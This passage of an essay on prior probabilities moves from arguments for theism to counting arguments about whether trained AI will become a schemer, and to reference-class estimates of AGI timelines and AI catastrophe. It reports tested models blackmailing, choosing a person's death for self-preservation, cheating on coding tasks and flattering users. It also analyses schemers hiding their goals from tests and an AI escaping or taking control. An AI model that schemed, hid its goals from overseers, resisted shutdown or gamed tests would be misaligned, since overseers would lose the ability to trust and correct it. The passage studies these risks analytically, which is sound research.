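His two questions suggest different numbers. If we divide the probability equally among the answers to each question, theism gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. We could also begin by asking whether everything basic is physical.

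| Division | Theism | Atheism | Axiarchism | Theism after a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three theories at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 98% |
| Is it an agent? If not, is it normative? | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 99% |
| Is everything basic physical? If not, is it an agent? | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 97% |

So Poston is wrong that there is only one way to divide these theories, but this makes little difference with evidence that strong. Which theories are on the list matters much more. He says his approach would survive if theism's prior were a tenth or even a hundredth, as long as it wasn't negligible, and it would in the sense that evidence could still make theism probable. But with a Bayes factor of 100, a prior of 1/100 rises to about 50%, not 98%.

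Poston excludes Zoroastrian dualism, in which a supremely good god opposes a limited evil one, because nothing explains the evil god's limits. He adds that if we spread probability evenly over all the limits such a god could have, its probability is zero. Each exact limit would have probability zero, but it doesn't follow that a limited god of some kind does, just as a dart can hit the board even though its chance of hitting any exact point is zero.

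Poston has a further argument, which he takes from earlier work by Miller. "All As are Bs" has infinitely many rivals of the form "all As are Bs except for one", "except for two", and so on. We find some exceptionless laws plausible, so he infers that they must be more probable than all these rivals combined. If unlimited power is like an exceptionless law, theism could likewise be more probable than all the hypotheses of a limited god combined. This is the strongest part of his case, but it depends on a comparison between gods and laws that his opponents may not accept.

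In *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, Swinburne (2012) rejects the equal shares for a different reason. He argues that a tendency to produce good things must belong to some substance, and that a substance with this tendency is less simple than God.

### Infinite ranges and infinite lists

Many arguments for theism appeal to *fine-tuning*, the claim that certain physical constants had to lie in very narrow ranges for life to be possible. Defenders of these arguments say that the constants would be very unlikely to fall in those ranges if naturalism were true. In *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2001), Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup object that this claim of improbability may not make sense.

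Suppose a constant could have any value from zero upwards, and that we give equal probability to each interval of length 1. If each interval has a probability of one in a billion, the first two billion intervals have a total probability of 2, which is impossible. Any other positive probability leads to the same problem. If each interval has a probability of zero, the total is zero instead of 1. We could give up the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many intervals must add up to the total, but every finite range would then have a probability of zero. The narrowness of the life-permitting range would no longer matter, because a range a billion times wider would have the same probability.

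Swinburne avoids this by making the distribution slightly uneven. Laws with small numbers are simpler, so low values are more probable than high ones, and the total can be 1. But this doesn't tell us how quickly the probabilities should fall, and distributions that favor low values can differ widely. A value between 2 and 3 has a probability of 12.5% if each one-unit interval is half as probable as the one before, but 0.98% if each is 99% as probable as the one before.

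Swinburne also faces a version of the cube factory problem, because an even spread over a constant is not an even spread over its powers. He illustrates this by writing the gravitational constant G as 1/d³. If d is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half of the range from 0 to 1, then G is as likely to be between 1 and 8 as to have any value above 8. He proposes using the simplest form of the law, which contains G rather than d. This is at least a reason to prefer one scale, which Bertrand's puzzle lacked. But dividing by a constant is hardly more complicated than multiplying by one, and an even spread over 1/G gives very different probabilities from an even spread over G.

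The same difficulty affects hypotheses about gods, since we can invent new ones without end. A god might know everything but have limited power, or have unlimited power and be evil. If they all get equal shares, each additional rival lowers the prior of theism towards zero. Ostrowick (2017), in *Whether God Exists*, quotes Swinburne's answer that the shares needn't be equal. Infinitely many hypotheses can have priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

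This shows that an infinite list needn't make the prior zero. But the prior depends on theism's place in the list. In first place it would have a prior of 1/2, and in twentieth place about one in a million. With a Bayes factor of 100, the posterior would be 99% in the first case and about 0.01% in the second.

### Whether the prior is inscrutable

A prior is *inscrutable* if nobody can determine its value, assuming it has one. Ostrowick argues that the prior of theism is inscrutable. We have no sample of universes from which to estimate how often a god exists. Modern objective Bayesian rules depend on background evidence, and without any they give each possibility the same probability. Ostrowick also rejects Swinburne's appeal to simplicity. He argues that we can't expect evidence to make the prior irrelevant either, because there are only a few kinds of evidence for theism and each counts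 roughly once.

This is a good case for saying that we don't know the prior, but Ostrowick also suggests that it may be virtually zero, because equal shares over an infinite list would make it so. If equal shares aren't a reliable way to set the prior, we can't use them to show that it is tiny, and an inscrutable prior could be 1/3.

Miller is more optimistic. He notes that people are often willing to give a rough probability for God's existence given all the evidence, and that this commits them to a prior. For example, someone who ends at 50% and accepts a Bayes factor of 100 must have started at about 1%. He sees no reason why the posterior should be easier to know than the prior, but this could equally be a reason to doubt the posterior. The calculation shows what prior a person is committed to, and someone who accepts the same Bayes factor but ends at 90% is committed to a different one.

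There are three main ways to continue the argument without an exact prior.

One option is to claim only that the evidence raises the probability of theism. Swinburne distinguishes *C-inductive* arguments, which raise the probability of their conclusion, from *P-inductive* arguments, which make it more probable than not. An argument that raises theism from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a good C-inductive argument, although theism remains very improbable. Bradley stresses this difference, arguing that Swinburne sometimes treats the fine-tuning argument as if it strongly supported theism, which it could do only if the prior weren't negligible.

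A C-inductive argument also depends on priors. Evidence raises the probability of theism only if the evidence is more probable given theism than given not-theism, and not-theism includes many hypotheses. Suppose that theism, naturalism and axiarchism are the only options, and that a universe with life has a probability of 1/2 given theism, 1/1,000 given naturalism and 9/10 given axiarchism.

| Axiarchism's share of not-theism | Probability of the evidence given not-theism | Bayes factor for theism |
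|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 50 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 68% | 0.74 |

In the last row, the same universe is evidence *against* theism. So someone who declines to estimate the priors of the alternatives may not even know whether the evidence supports theism or counts against it.

Elliott Sober recommends **comparing likelihoods alone**, which means asking only which of two hypotheses makes the evidence more probable. In the example above, the evidence favors theism over naturalism by 500 to 1, and axiarchism over theism by 1.8 to 1, whatever the priors are. But such comparisons don't tell us what to believe. In Sober's own example, the hypothesis that gremlins are bowling in the attic makes a noise up there very probable, but nobody should believe it.

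The likelihoods may also be hard to know. Sober doubts that we can say what a designer would do without independent knowledge of the designer's aims. Swinburne estimates the probability that God would create human beings at 1/2, but concedes that we can't really give exact probabilities to God's actions. Naturalism covers every possible set of physical laws. According to Swinburne, the probability of life given naturalism is therefore an average over all of them, weighted by their simplicity, and no mathematician today could calculate it. That average needs priors too. Comparing likelihoods avoids priors only when both hypotheses are specific enough to give the evidence a definite probability.

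Swinburne says that when we lack exact numbers, we can read Bayes' theorem as a set of claims about which probabilities are greater. For example, if two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the one with the higher prior has the higher posterior. This is correct and often useful, but as Miller points out, a hypothesis can be more probable than each of its main rivals and still be improbable. Theism might have a probability of 20% while each of ten rivals had 8%. To show that theism is more probable than not, Swinburne has to compare it with all its rivals combined.

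### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound on a prior is easier to defend than a lower bound. A hypothesis has a prior of at most 1/10 if nine others are each at least as plausible and no two of the ten can both be true. Draper's argument from aesthetic deism uses the same reasoning with a single rival. If he has overlooked some hypotheses, the bound still holds, because further rivals can only lower the probability of theism.

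Showing that a prior is at least 1/10 requires showing that all the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of, together have at most 9/10. Poston tries to do this by arguing that every theory outside his short list is too implausible to matter. His value for theism falls somewhat if he has overlooked a few good theories, and may fall to almost nothing if he has overlooked many.

Even when a prior is inscrutable, we may be able to show that it isn't high, but it is much harder to show that it isn't extremely low. An upper bound alone helps only if it is small. If all we know is that the prior is below 1/2, a Bayes factor of 100 could leave the posterior anywhere from almost 0 to 99%.

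## Judging arguments that count the possible goals of an AI

Some people argue that an AI's goals will probably be bad for humans because most possible goals are. For instance, a powerful AI's goal might be to make as many paperclips or staples as possible, and few such goals would leave room for people. This is a *counting argument*, which infers that a feature is likely because more possibilities have it than lack it. It is the closest thing in the AI debate to an a priori case for catastrophe, since it seems to require no observations of AI.

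Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a related argument on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI may end up pursuing things its developers never trained it to pursue, because there are many ways to perform well in training. For example, an AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors.

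The simplest version of the argument proves too much. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, so the same reasoning would imply that factories are very unlikely to build one. Like a factory, training selects among possibilities, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that training won't select well enough.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examines one such reason in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps that tend to increase its *reward*, a score for good performance. Suppose they reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model whose goal is gold coins will score well, but so will a model whose goal is paperclips, if it has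 worked out that collecting coins now will help it gain power later.

The strict version of the argument runs as follows:

1. To get a high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something that nearly always goes with gold coins, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can get a high reward with almost any long-term goal.
3. So more of the possible models that get a high reward are schemers.
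4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because training might favor non-schemers as a group. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant, treating each restaurant as equally likely gives a 91% probability that Bob ate Chinese food last night. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and treating each cuisine as equally likely gives 50%. Similarly, Carlsmith sorts models that get a high reward into schemers and three kinds of non-schemer. Treating the four kinds as equally likely would give schemers a probability of 25%, while treating individual goals as equally likely would give them nearly 100%.

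He finds a hazy version more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training won't produce one. His overall estimate for a model that has goals and understands its own situation is also about 25%, but he reaches it by weighing many considerations, not by assigning equal probability to four kinds of model.

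Even a very lopsided count might not matter much. Carlsmith illustrates this with a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer goals for every other goal that gets a high reward. If each training step at least halves the remaining goals, 100 steps could cancel the schemers' advantage, and Carlsmith understands that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

These steps would have to favor non-schemers, however, and the argument assumes that both kinds of model get a high reward. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that schemers have to do may make the difference. In his rough calculation, deciding to behave well takes about 0.1% of a schemer's computation, while having a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of its parameters. Training might therefore favor models that don't scheme. These figures are very uncertain, but they depend on how neural networks work, so an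 argument that uses them is no longer a priori.

### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A neural network *overfits* when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, but one that overfits can give almost any answers to them. The parallel argument is that more of the possible networks therefore overfit, so we should expect training to produce one that does.

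Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The training data contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions solve all of them, and the proportion of these functions that also solve more than half of the test problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new problems.

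Networks can also overfit. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. Those networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%.

This shows that training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data. The strict argument depends on something like random selection to get from its third step to its fourth, so Belrose and Pope are right that this inference is unsound without further support.

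### Whether goals are basic

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference. The principle works for the faces of a die because people design dice so that each face comes up equally often. It fails even for dice if we assign equal probability to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, because dice almost never stop on a corner.

A defender could follow Huemer and apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in explanation. If an AI's goal explains its behavior, we could give equal probability to each goal but not to each function, and the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope answer that goals aren't basic. In their view, an AI has no separate part that contains its goal. It learns many habits that different situations trigger, and its "goal" is our summary of the resulting behavior.

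Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does overall. For example, a hospital planning system could generate many plans and pick the one with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope think it would be unlikely to come up with a plan to blackmail the hospital, because such a plan wouldn't best match the features that its risk estimate depends on.

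Carlsmith objects that goals sometimes explain behavior. Someone may book a flight to New York because she wants to go there, and a capable AI might plan in the same way. This objection seems fair, but it doesn't justify the counting argument. If goals explain behavior, training explains the goals, so under Huemer's rule, we should look at training instead of giving every goal equal probability.

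Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give the spontaneous emergence of scheming a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less". The failure of the counting argument doesn't justify this number. Someone who drops a bad argument for scheming should return to the probability she would have had without it, which could be 0.1% or 10%. Belrose and Pope do give other reasons, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices a chance to escape. That is evidence about neural networks, and people can accept much of the criticism of counting while weighing such evidence differently. One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* agrees that training larger networks with today's basic methods probably won't produce a schemer, but puts the probability at about 5%.

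### What we should have expected about overfitting

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith says that overfitting deserved a substantial probability before anyone had the evidence, and that the hazy argument makes only the same claim about scheming. Suppose Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant. If we know only that he ate out, Chinese food is a good guess. We then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 movie theaters and only 100 golf courses. The same reasoning would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the movies, but that mistake tells us little about where he eats.

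This defends the hazy argument but not the strict one. A forecaster who gave every function equal probability would have been so sure of overfitting that a single network that generalized would have shown her assumption was wrong. The same result would have only mildly surprised someone who gave overfitting a 50% chance.

But the hazy argument still stands because it implies so little. "Substantial weight" could mean 5% or 50%, so the argument gives neither a value for the prior nor a definite bound. Carlsmith calls it unprincipled and informal, and he worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

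The success of neural networks could still count against scheming if we knew why they generalize. If Bob had crossed another city to find Mexican food, we would change our guess about his dinner. Belrose and Pope would similarly need to identify a feature that training favors and schemers lack. Carlsmith doubts that consistency is such a feature, since a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Simplicity is another candidate, but schemers might have simpler goals than other models.

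Other commenters argue that networks avoid overfitting because people found ways to prevent it. One says that early attempts probably did overfit, so today's success doesn't show that overfitting was a bad guess at the start, but admits to not knowing the history well. People might also have to find ways to prevent scheming, and they may not get many attempts. A note in Belrose and Pope's essay lends this argument some support. They say that wider networks never generalize worse than narrow ones, but the note explains that this holds when developers adjust the starting parameters and the learning rate to the network's width. If overfitting depends partly on developers' skill, scheming may too, and we can't learn how skilled they will be by counting goals.

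### Counting programs instead of functions

Several critics say that Belrose and Pope's parallel should count programs rather than functions, because many different programs can compute the same function. One commenter imagines a one-megabyte file that contains a program. If the program stores the training examples in a table that takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such programs. If it instead uses a simple rule that takes up a thousandth of the file, 7,992,000 bits are free, so there are 2^7,992,000 such programs. Giving every program the same probability therefore favors generalizing, even though giving every function the same probability favors overfitting.

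The parallel doesn't refute this kind of count, but the count now depends on description length, as the universal prior does. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, a figure Carlsmith uses in a footnote, so that picking one takes 50 bits. A non-schemer needs one particular concept as its goal, while a schemer can have any of them. But the schemer needs s extra bits to reason about when to behave well and when to stop. All else being equal, the odds of a schemer are 2^(50 − s) to 1.

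| Extra bits for scheming | Odds of a schemer | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |

A difference of 20 bits, less than three letters of text, moves the probability from 99.9% to 0.1%. One commenter argues that the number of extra bits is small for any powerful AI, because it can already plan and deceive whatever its goals are. But the figure of 50 bits may also be too high. Training constantly involves what the developers want, so that concept may be much easier to pick out than an average one. We would have to study how models represent goals to find out which effect is larger.

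### Chords and the space of goals

A forum post from May 2026 compares counting goals to Bertrand's question about a random chord of a circle, whose answer depends on how the chord is chosen. The post argues that a "random" goal is just as undefined until we know the process that produces it. Listing an AI's possible goals reduces a complicated mind to something simpler, which can distort proportions, as a Mercator map does when it makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The post also argues that we should be uncertain about AI motives and distrust confident predictions of either safety or disaster.

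An objector replies that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals have a tiny share of almost any space. The author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, which seems right, because it counts the spaces in which that share is low. The result depends on how much weight each space gets. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 spaces of goals, and friendly goals have a share of one in a million in 99 of them and one-half in the other. If she gives the spaces equal weight, the probability of a friendly goal is about 0.5%. If she gives 90% of the weight to the unusual space because it best fits how developers train AI, the probability is 45%.

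The objector has a better point about specific goals. A very specific goal should have a low probability unless we have some reason to expect it. It would be absurd to give a 50% probability to an AI devoting itself to building catgirls just because we don't know how its goals will form. But we have some reason to expect friendliness, because developers try to train models to be friendly, and whether they succeed is a question about training.

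The objector also proposes counting the possible parameter settings of an enormous network. Of the settings that would produce a superintelligent AI, the objector says, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce a friendly one. The post's author replies that, of all possible DNA sequences that produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

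Counting possible goals may settle little, as the objector's own example shows. Purely for illustration, the objector starts with odds of 1 to 10^9,999 that a random superintelligent network is friendly. Training on a large amount of data raises the probability to perhaps 20%, and further training raises it to perhaps 50%. The objector acknowledges that nearly all of the final estimate comes from beliefs about training.

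### Evidence about trained models

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) discusses several observations that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs that AI models have alien drives. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail, and in a scenario Anthropic had invented, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively after an update.

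Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that humans do all these things too, so the behavior fits human-like drives better than alien ones. They add that it is rare. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that the drives are alien, but human-like drives can also be unsafe. Blackmail is evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behavior developers want, even if it doesn't show whether the model's motives are alien.

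They also object to counting the motives that could make an AI act friendly. Most possible reasons for bringing cookies to the office may not be generous, but nobody concludes that a coworker who brings them is probably a poisoner. The comparison gives a reason not to infer an AI's motive by counting the possible ones. But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, and we know much less about why AI models behave as they do.

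In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which may make their motives less alien than we would expect from counting possible goals. He also argues that alien motives need not be dangerous, because if current models generalize well despite having many strange drives, more powerful ones might too.

Good behavior is weaker evidence against scheming than it may appear, because schemers try to behave well. Suppose a schemer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing itself in each test, and other models never appear to scheme. A forecaster who starts with a 25% probability that a model is a schemer would lower it to 11% after 1,000 tests with no sign of scheming, and to 0.2% after 5,000. But if a schemer that can hide its goals in one test can hide them in every test, she learns very little from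 the extra tests.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that gives more direct evidence about how training shapes goals. A model learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. It learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in about 2% of the training games, the model learned to collect it. Training can therefore produce the wrong goal, but a small change in the training data can sometimes correct it. It is unclear whether this would work for a model that understands its training and wants to preserve its goal.

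Such results are evidence about AI, not part of an intrinsic prior, because nobody could have worked them out by listing possible goals, and because different training methods might have produced different results.

A forecaster also has to estimate how likely scheming is to lead to catastrophe, because a schemer may never gain enough power to cause one. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% if advanced AI systems scheme and 1% if they don't. A 25% probability of scheming then gives a 5.8% probability of catastrophe, while a 0.1% probability of scheming gives 1.0%. In this example, a 250-fold disagreement about scheming leads to a less than sixfold disagreement about catastrophe.

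## Using reference classes in place of an intrinsic prior

Counting an AI's possible goals didn't give the forecaster a usable starting probability, so she might count past events instead. An insurer estimating how likely a driver is to crash looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those similar drivers are a *reference class*, a set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome is used as its probability in a new case.

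Starting from a reference class is often sensible, but it doesn't produce an intrinsic prior. If 5% of the drivers in a city crash each year, 5% is the probability of a crash given that record, so the record is already part of the background k. Even an excellent reference class can't show that a crash, or an AI catastrophe, has some definite probability before any investigation. An insurer using the 5% figure also has to assume that next year's drivers will resemble last year's, which the record alone can't show.

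A forecaster who only wants a number to combine with a Bayes factor may not mind any of this, but she still needs past cases that she can count.

### The rule of succession

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that because humanity has never gone extinct, we can't establish a relative frequency of extinction. Zero cases in 70 years would suggest a probability of zero, which is far too confident. Laplace's *rule of succession* avoids this. Like Huemer's defense of learning from experience, it gives every trial the same unknown chance p of producing the event and spreads probability evenly over the possible values of p. After n trials without the event, the probability that the next trial produces it is

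∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if we had seen two extra trials before we started counting, one with the event and one without. The probability of at least one occurrence in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

Suppose the forecaster treats each year as a trial and wants the probability of an AI catastrophe in the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. She has to decide which year to count as the first trial.

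| Start of the count | Years without catastrophe | Probability by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The origin of our species | about 300,000 | 0.02% |
| The beginning of AI research in 1956 | 70 | 51% |
| The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 | 4 | 94% |

The first count includes hundreds of thousands of years in which nobody could have built an AI, and the last is so short that the answer comes almost entirely from the assumption that every value of p is equally likely. The rule also assumes that p never changes, which is hard to believe when the technology is improving quickly.

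The record of survival may also mislead us. Nobody would be around to record an extinction, so past frequencies understate the risk of events that leave no observers, as Rowe and Beard note.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapts the rule to estimate when people will build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His results aren't probabilities of catastrophe, since AGI might arrive and do no harm.

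By the end of 2020, researchers had been trying to build AGI for 64 years without success. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But the rule implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

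Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's 1/2 with a lower *first-trial probability*. If this is 1/N, the probability of success after n failures is 1/(N + n) under his preferred settings. He uses reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, to judge that N should be between 100 and 1,000. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior", though he grants in a footnote that it is technically a posterior, because it takes the failures up to 2020 into account.

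The last column of the table adds the years 2021 to 2025 as five more failures.

| First-trial probability | Probability for 2021 | AGI by the end of 2036, as of 2020 | AGI by the end of 2036, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

AI systems became far more capable during those five years, yet every probability falls, because the rule uses only the fact that nobody has built AGI. Davidson recognizes that his framework leaves out evidence about how close AGI is. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Lowering them for that reason is much harder to defend in 2026.

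He also tries replacing years as the unit of trial with percentage increases in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computation developers use for the largest systems. The next table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036 for each unit. Some of the figures for computation also assume a later start.

| Unit of trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
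| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The numbers are higher in the lower rows because he expected research and computation to grow fast, which puts more trials in the years before 2036. After weighting the different versions, he gets about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for one. This objection can be answered by assuming a probability for a longer period, such as a 10% chance of AGI arriving within the first 20 years. That requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with one-year trials, or about 1/2,161 with one-month trials. Both then give 6.2% for the 16 years after 2020, so the length of the trial no longer matters. But somebody still has to choose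 the 10%, because the record of failures doesn't determine it.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff applies reference classes to catastrophe itself. He notes that, according to Philip Tetlock's research, the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. So he collects many sets of past cases that superhuman AI might resemble and works out how often the cases in each set led to extinction or something comparable.

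He summarizes each class with two averages. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary one, and the largest estimates dominate it. His geometric mean averages the logarithms of the odds, so very small estimates pull it down. For example, 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of 5% and a geometric mean of about 0.1%. These are his results for extinction over fifty years.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
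|---|---|---|
| Animals after the arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Defective products, such as recalled cars | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The geometric mean for AI systems is the higher one because he replaced estimates of zero before calculating it. He gives the most weight to the first class, then to known threats, and much less to the rest. Overall, he concludes that the prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 could be anywhere from 1/10,000 to 1/6.

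The choice of mean alone changes the combined figure by a factor of more than 100. Choices within a single reference class can matter even more. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived, as did 67% of genera, the groups into which biologists sort species. These are the relevant frequencies if AI is to us as humans were to those animals. But other apes are intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has driven another species to extinction. He therefore also divides the human figures by the number of living great apes or primates.

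| The newcomer is comparable to | Share of large-animal species lost | Share of genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 67% |
| An average great ape | 6.3% | 17% |
| An average primate | 0.11% | 0.9% |

All six numbers come from the same extinctions. To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether superhuman AI would be more like a human or a typical monkey, which requires an opinion about AI.

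She also has to decide how fast AI would act. Those extinctions took thousands of years, so at the same pace AI would cause almost none in its first fifty years. If we measure time by the amount of computation instead, Freitas-Groff estimates that the whole process would fit into fifty years. He gives each view half the weight, which lowers 50% to 25%.

The class of earlier inventions contains no extinctions, so he uses a relative of Laplace's rule that gives a probability of extinction of 1/(2n + 2) after n harmless inventions. The probability is 0.6% if he counts about 80 threatening inventions separately and 5% if he sorts them into nine categories. Nine harmless categories are weak evidence of safety, because even if each had a 40% chance of ending humanity, we would have a 1% chance of surviving them all.

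He had even less data on AI systems. By 2023, AI had killed people in a few dozen incidents at most, and none of the statistical distributions he used to extrapolate to eight billion deaths passed a test of fit. Even with data from later incidents, we would learn little from small accidents about an AI that was trying to take control.

He describes the fifty-year figures as risks in the first fifty years of superhuman AI, so they are probabilities for 2070 only if such AI arrives almost immediately. If it had a 20% chance of arriving in time, a 4% risk would fall to 0.8%.

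### From extinction to disempowerment

Freitas-Groff also estimates that AGI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources. He suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between this range and the one for extinction.

That doesn't follow, because the second range consists mostly of shares, not probabilities. One of its reference classes is governments and corporations, which he treats as more intelligent than any individual. Companies own more than half of the world's assets, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state, but people still run both. Similarly, humans could keep firm control while AI manages 60% of the economy, or lose it while AI manages only 5%, if that 5% includes the crucial part. A forecaster whose definition of catastrophe includes disempowerment can't take the probability of catastrophe from these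 figures.

### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

Superhuman AI would belong to several of these classes, as a new invention, a more capable newcomer and an alleged threat to humanity. The arithmetic means for those three classes differ by a factor of up to 1,200. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we can't determine from the frequencies which class to use. Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects most accounts of probability, including many that don't define it as frequency.

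A common response is to use the narrowest class with enough data. An insurer can narrow "drivers in this city" to "drivers under 25 in this city" and still have thousands of cases. But narrowing "inventions" to "inventions that make plans", and then to "inventions that plan better than any person", leaves no past cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They say we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

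One reply is that every event is unique in some respects. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They accept that such events differ from AI extinction only in degree, but the degree matters a great deal. They suggest that estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which an insurer can tolerate, whereas the estimates in Freitas-Groff's exercise vary by factors of hundreds or thousands.

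He has a fair answer to the objection that people will just trade rival reference classes. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability. Someone who gives 10%, for instance, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, and a critic can then ask how far that comparison holds. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle how much weight each class should get.

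Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also doesn't show that the probability is low. If animal extinctions are no evidence about AI, then neither are the many inventions that turned out to be harmless.

### Probabilities without precedents

A probability can be supported without a reference class. Astronomers on a planet that no large object has ever hit could still estimate the probability of a collision, because they know how objects move. Suppose they see a moon-sized object approaching, and their measurements leave it equally likely to pass anywhere along a line 100,000 km long. If the planet covers 13,000 km of that line, the probability of a collision is 13%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 20,000 km and raise the probability to 65%, or show that the object will miss.

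Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids for much the same reason. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. The resulting probabilities rest on a lot of evidence, so they aren't intrinsic priors either.

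Knowledge of mechanisms cannot yet do the same for AI. Researchers can measure how often a training method produces the wrong goal, as in the game where a model learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. But people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, such as whether capable systems will resist correction, while the astronomers all accept the same laws of motion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics of impacts. Until someone does, a forecaster who reasons from mechanisms still has to decide for herself how much weight to give each rival theory.

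## Testing whether evidence overrides the choice of prior

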